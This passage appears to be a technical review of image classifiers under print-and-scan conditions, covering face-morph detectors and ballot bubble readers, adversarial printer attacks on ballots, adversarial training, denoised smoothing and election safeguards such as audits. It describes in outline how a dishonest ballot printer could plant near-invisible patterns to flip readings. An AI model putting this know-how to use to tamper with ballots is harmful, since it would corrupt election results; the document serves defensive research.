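Networks trained only on prints were nearly useless on the originals. When originals made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy on originals rose to between 80.6 and 96.3 per cent, depending on the network, and accuracy on prints hardly changed. Adding originals to the training set serves the same purpose as adding identity pairs when training a denoiser.

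Joren and colleagues also trained the networks to identify which printer had produced a block, and the networks were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore recognise printers it was trained on and could learn to treat each one differently, but unfamiliar printers remain a problem.

None of the networks came near 99 per cent on prints, probably because printing destroys much of the fine texture that distinguishes a blurred photograph from an untouched one. A filled bubble survives printing easily, so ballot classifiers should do far better.

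### Training on simulated prints

Researchers can avoid most of the printing by simulating it. Ferrara and colleagues used their print-and-scan model to train detectors of face morphs. They trained four networks on digital photographs, then for one more pass on simulated prints. The test set had 130 genuine photographs and 100 morphs, which a professional photographer had physically printed. The table gives the results in per cent for the version trained on five crops of each photograph.

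| Network | Accuracy, digital training only | Accuracy, with simulated prints | Equal error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 83.5 | 32.7, 13.9 |
| VGG19 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 30.4, 24.8 |
| VGG-Face16 | 56.5 | 93.5 | 11.3, 6.1 |
| VGG-Face2 | 45.7 | 86.5 | 15.7, 6.1 |

The gains in accuracy make the method look more powerful than it was. A detector that labelled every photograph a morph would be 43.5 per cent accurate on this test, exactly AlexNet's accuracy before the extra training. Printing had shifted the networks' output scores so far that the old threshold no longer separated the two classes. VGG-Face16 already had an equal error rate of 11.3 per cent, so moving its threshold would have raised its accuracy to about 89 per cent without any retraining. Training on simulated prints added about 5 percentage points to that, but it also spared the team from collecting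 real prints to set a new threshold.

The team also chose the simulator's settings to make its output look like the printed photographs in this test set, which may have helped. On SOTAMD, a harder benchmark that covers several countries' passport procedures, the equal error rate on printed photographs was 37.1 per cent. This was lower than the 43 to 54 per cent of the three rival methods, but still too high for practical use.

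Purnekar and colleagues point out that fitting such a model to a particular printer and scanner takes time because some of its settings depend on unknown properties of the devices. Their learned simulators don't need manual fitting, but they must be trained on real scans.

Varied training may help even if it does not imitate printing. Of the eight detectors that Paulo and colleagues tested, SelfMAD++ lost the least accuracy on prints, with its equal error rate rising from 1.06 to about 8 per cent. It was trained on many kinds of simulated morphing flaws but no prints. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one detector, which was also the most accurate of the eight on digital photographs.

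### A fair comparison for ballots

The classifiers in both ballot studies were trained on scans of commercially printed ballots, not on office laser prints. Neither study reports a classifier trained on the newly printed bubbles, so they don't show whether the denoiser works better than simply training on such prints.

The UConn Voter Center's dataset has labels and printed copies for 42,679 training images, so researchers could run most of the comparison without printing anything. For each classifier design, they would test five systems on the same scans:

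- the digitally trained classifier alone
- the same classifier with its threshold reset on a few printed bubbles
- the same classifier behind the denoiser
- a classifier trained on printed and digital bubbles together
- a classifier trained on denoised bubbles, behind the denoiser

The researchers should train the denoiser and the retrained classifiers on the same printed bubbles. They should keep whole sheets and at least one printer out of training, and report accuracy for each type of mark. They should also test the digital originals, since the 2025 denoiser lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on them. If the fourth system matches the third, the denoiser is worth having only where the classifier cannot be changed.

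### Adversarial training

Ordinary prints contain only accidental damage, so training on them does little to prepare a classifier for an attacker. Adversarial training adds deliberate damage. At each step, the training program attacks the current classifier, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier reads the attacked images correctly:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

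The maximum inside the brackets is the usual attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each training update requires about eleven times as much computing as usual.

Adversarial training has held up better than input cleaning under adaptive attack, but its protection is far from complete. The leading defence that Mahmood and colleagues cite, an adversarially trained classifier from 2023, reached 70.69 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its clean accuracy was about 93 per cent, while the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99 per cent. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy to about 74 per cent. Both robust accuracy figures are for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, half the budget that counts as imperceptible on a printed ballot.

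Bubbles are simpler than photographs, so a ballot classifier might do much better. But no amount of training can make it reliably tell a faint mark from a blank bubble if an attacker can change each pixel enough. Suppose a voter's tick is at most 32 grey levels darker than the paper at any pixel. An image halfway between the blank bubble and the ticked one is then within 16 levels of both at every pixel. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can turn either bubble into this same image, and the classifier will give it the same label in both cases, so one of the two attacks succeeds.

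A dishonest ballot printer can attack only blank bubbles, which makes defense easier. Adversarial training can then perturb only these bubbles, so the classifier has to ignore only marks at most 16 levels darker than the paper, which a person might also miss.

The conflict is worse under the l2 norm. A tick that covers 40 pixels and is 0.2 (51 grey levels) darker than the paper has an l2 size of 0.2 × √40, or about 1.26. The tick is easy to see, yet it is within the budget of 2 for imperceptible attack patterns, which was based on the election experts' answers. A classifier that fully resists l2 attacks of size 2 on blank bubbles must therefore discard this vote. Election officials would have to decide which faint marks count before anyone could choose a training budget.

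Neither ballot team reports adversarial training, but the 2026 results show a similar trade-off. When Kamal and colleagues trained the linear classifier only on blank and filled bubbles, it classified every attacked digital bubble correctly under all six attacks at the imperceptible budgets. But its accuracy on the validation set with marginal marks was 90.3 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for the version trained on such marks.

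CaiT, trained on the same blank and filled bubbles, classified 100 per cent of them correctly under the l-infinity attack and 99.9 per cent under l2, but only 49.6 per cent under l1. Adversarial training for ballots should therefore include attacks in several norms, and it should pass the attacked images through a simulated printer. Without the simulated printer, the classifier would be trained on patterns that printing destroys and might remain vulnerable to those that survive.

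### Denoised smoothing

Adversarial training comes without a proof, so a better attack may always lower its score. Randomised smoothing does come with a proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in its now standard form in 2019. Denoised smoothing is a version that works with an ordinary classifier, because a denoiser first removes most of the noise that the method adds. It has four steps:

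1. Make many copies of the scan and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ at every pixel.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser trained on noise of this kind.
3. Classify each denoised copy.
4. Report the class with the most votes.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning class, with p above one half. For a classifier with two classes, the answer cannot change for any image within this l2 distance of the scan:

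R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ is 0.25, or 64 grey levels, and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the scan barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. If an attacker changes the scan by δ, the winning share can fall no lower than:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

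Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With the same numbers and a change of size 0.5, the winning class's share of the vote is at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63 per cent, so it still wins. When the size of the change reaches R, this lower limit falls to 50 per cent and the guarantee ends.

The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one function and assumes nothing about either, so it covers attackers who know all the weights, like those who defeated the earlier input-cleaning defences. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make the guarantee false. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because a blank bubble that the system misreads can also have a large certified radius.

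The certified radius is usually small. A program can test only a finite number of copies, so it must use a cautious lower estimate of p. If 100,000 copies all agree, that estimate is about 0.99993 at 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Turning one white pixel black is a change of size 1, so even a unanimous vote would not certify the reading against it.

To certify a radius of 2 with that many copies, σ would have to be at least 0.52, or about 134 grey levels of noise at every pixel. A filled bubble might still be readable through it. The faint tick of size 1.26 would be classified as blank even if the noise didn't hide it, because it falls within a radius of 2 around a blank bubble.

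Results on photographs are impressive but cover smaller changes. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour photograph, that changes each colour value of each pixel by less than half a grey level, whereas an l2 budget of 2 on a bubble allows about 11 levels at every pixel.

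#### Why one pass through a denoiser earns no guarantee

The ballot denoisers run once on each scan, without added noise or a vote. Nothing in such a network limits how sharply its output can change, so it may turn two nearly identical scans into a clean blank bubble and a bubble with a grey smear. Voting over noisy copies of each scan prevents such jumps from deciding the answer, because two nearby scans produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

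Printing also adds random noise, but it cannot replace the Gaussian noise in the proof. The distribution of printing noise depends on the image and the machine, and the tabulator normally receives only one scan of each ballot. The 2025 denoiser is small enough to run thousands of times per bubble, but it would first need retraining on Gaussian noise.

#### Why the guarantee stops at the scanner

The certified radius applies to the image that enters the system, which is the scan. A ballot printer changes the file. If S stands for printing and scanning, x for the clean file and δ for the attacker's change, the guarantee around the clean scan helps only if:

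‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖₂ < R

A limit on δ does not ensure this, because printing can enlarge a change. Suppose the attacker darkens all 2,000 pixels by 4 grey levels, an l2 change of 0.70. A printer whose shades are 7 levels apart might round each pixel to the next darker shade. The scan would then change by about 1.23, which is outside a radius of 1 even though the change in the file is within it.

Kamal and colleagues found that printing errors can be as large as the attack. Their digital and printed l2 patterns differed by 0.058 per pixel on average, or an l2 distance of about 2.6 over the whole bubble, compared with an attack budget of 2. Much of that difference is printing noise that a clean bubble would also have, so it does not measure how far tampering moves a scan. Comparing scans of clean and attacked copies of the same bubbles would measure this, but only as an estimate for one printer,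 not a proof. The defender also cannot add the noise before printing, because the attacker controls the printer.

### Inspecting blank ballots

Election officials can check for tampering before any voter receives a ballot by scanning a random sample of the delivered sheets and comparing each bubble with the approved design. Mahmood and colleagues note that the bubbles on a ballot are supposed to be identical, so officials can also compare one candidate's bubble with the others on the same sheet.

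Averaging scans makes a faint pattern easier to find if enough of the ballots carry it. Suppose toner noise has a typical size of 15 grey levels at each pixel and the attacker's pattern is 5 levels deep, so the noise hides the pattern in a single scan. In the average of 100 scans, the noise shrinks to 1.5 levels, while a pattern that is on every ballot stays at 5. But if only one ballot in 20 carries the pattern, it shrinks to a quarter of a level and is lost in the remaining noise.

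A simpler test is to run unmarked ballots through the tabulator, since any vote it reports must be false. In the earlier example of a Nevada legislative race, the attacker had to compromise about 5 per cent of the ballots. A random sample of 59 blank ballots has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these, because the chance of including none is 0.95 to the power 59, which is just under 0.05. If the tabulator misreads only some of the tampered bubbles, officials need a larger sample.

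Both tests miss ballots that arrive after the inspection, including those that a polling place prints on demand. They also don't check how the tabulator reads voters' own marks. Neither ballot study measured how often such an inspection would find the printed patterns.

### Sending doubtful marks to people

An adversarial ballot bubble should look blank to a person, so human review can stop the attack if the system refers the right bubbles. The classifier's confidence is a poor way to choose them, because the attacks raise the score of the wrong class and the classifier may label a blank bubble as a vote with high confidence.

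The amount of ink is a more independent signal. Under the l-infinity budget of 16/255, an attacker can darken 2,000 pixels by a total of at most 2,000 × 16/255, or about 125 units, where one unit is a white pixel turned black. The maximum is about 89 units for an l2 budget of 2 and 20 units for an l1 budget of 20. A filled oval that darkens 500 pixels by 0.8 adds 400 units. Officials could refer every bubble that the classifier calls marked but that has less than, say, 200 units of added ink. This rule would catch attacks within all three budgets, provided that officials set the threshold using real scans, since dot gain also adds ink.

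The rule would create more work, because a person would also have to review ticks, crosses and other light marks. It would miss a genuine faint vote that the classifier labels as blank, unless officials also referred blanks with a little extra ink. Reviewers should look at the paper or the raw scan, since the denoiser may have erased a stroke.

Officials also cannot assume that a classifier will refer more images for manual checks when it makes more errors. Paulo and colleagues note that NIST found mostly false alarms on printed genuine photographs, which would lead to extra checks, whereas their own worst detector missed more morphs. A change of printer could therefore reduce referrals while errors increase.

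Tabulators already return a ballot to the voter if it has too many marks in a race. This can reveal an attack when the voter chose another candidate, but not when the voter left the race blank, because the false vote is then the only mark. Mahmood and colleagues recommend that researchers also explore private alerts for marginal marks, so that voters can correct a misreading. An alert that depends on the attacked classifier would have the same weakness as the classifier's confidence score.

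### Auditing the paper by hand

A risk-limiting audit after the election does not depend on the classifier. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence for the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. A person would count a tampered blank as blank. On a ballot that the tabulator rejected for having two marks, a person would see one mark and count the vote.

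If the machine records its reading of each ballot, auditors can compare that record with the paper ballot. In the ballot-printing attack, each misread ballot moves the margin by one vote, by adding one for the rival or taking one from the leader. To reverse a 2-point lead, the attacker must therefore make the machine misread more than 2 per cent of the ballots. A random sample of 149 ballots would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors. A formal audit would set its own sample size, and a single discrepancy would not prove an attack, but it would give auditors a reason to look further.

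The audit works whether the error came from the printer, the denoiser or the counting software. However, Mahmood and colleagues point out that these audits detect only whether the reported outcome is wrong, and that tracing the source of the error can be difficult or impossible. An audit protects only the races it covers, and it needs a complete set of paper ballots that nobody has altered since the vote.

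### Choosing a measure

A county could combine these measures by training its classifier on printed bubbles for accuracy, testing blank ballots before the election and auditing the paper afterwards.

| Aim | Suitable measure | Evidence needed before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Read printed images accurately | Train the classifier on printed and digital images | Accuracy for each type of mark, on sheets and printers kept out of training |
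| Read them without changing the classifier | Denoiser | The same, plus accuracy on digital images and a gain over resetting the threshold |
| Make small attacks harder | Adversarial training | Printed adaptive attacks under several norms, and accuracy on faint marks |
| Prove that small changes to a scan cannot alter the reading | Denoised smoothing | Certified radii larger than the measured effect of tampering on scans |
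| Find tampered ballots before voting | Inspect and test random blank ballots | Detection rate on sheets tampered with on purpose |
| Stop false votes during the count | Human review of light marks | Share of planted patterns referred, and the number of ballots to review |
| Correct a wrong result | Risk-limiting hand audit | Secure paper, a random sample and coverage of the race in question |
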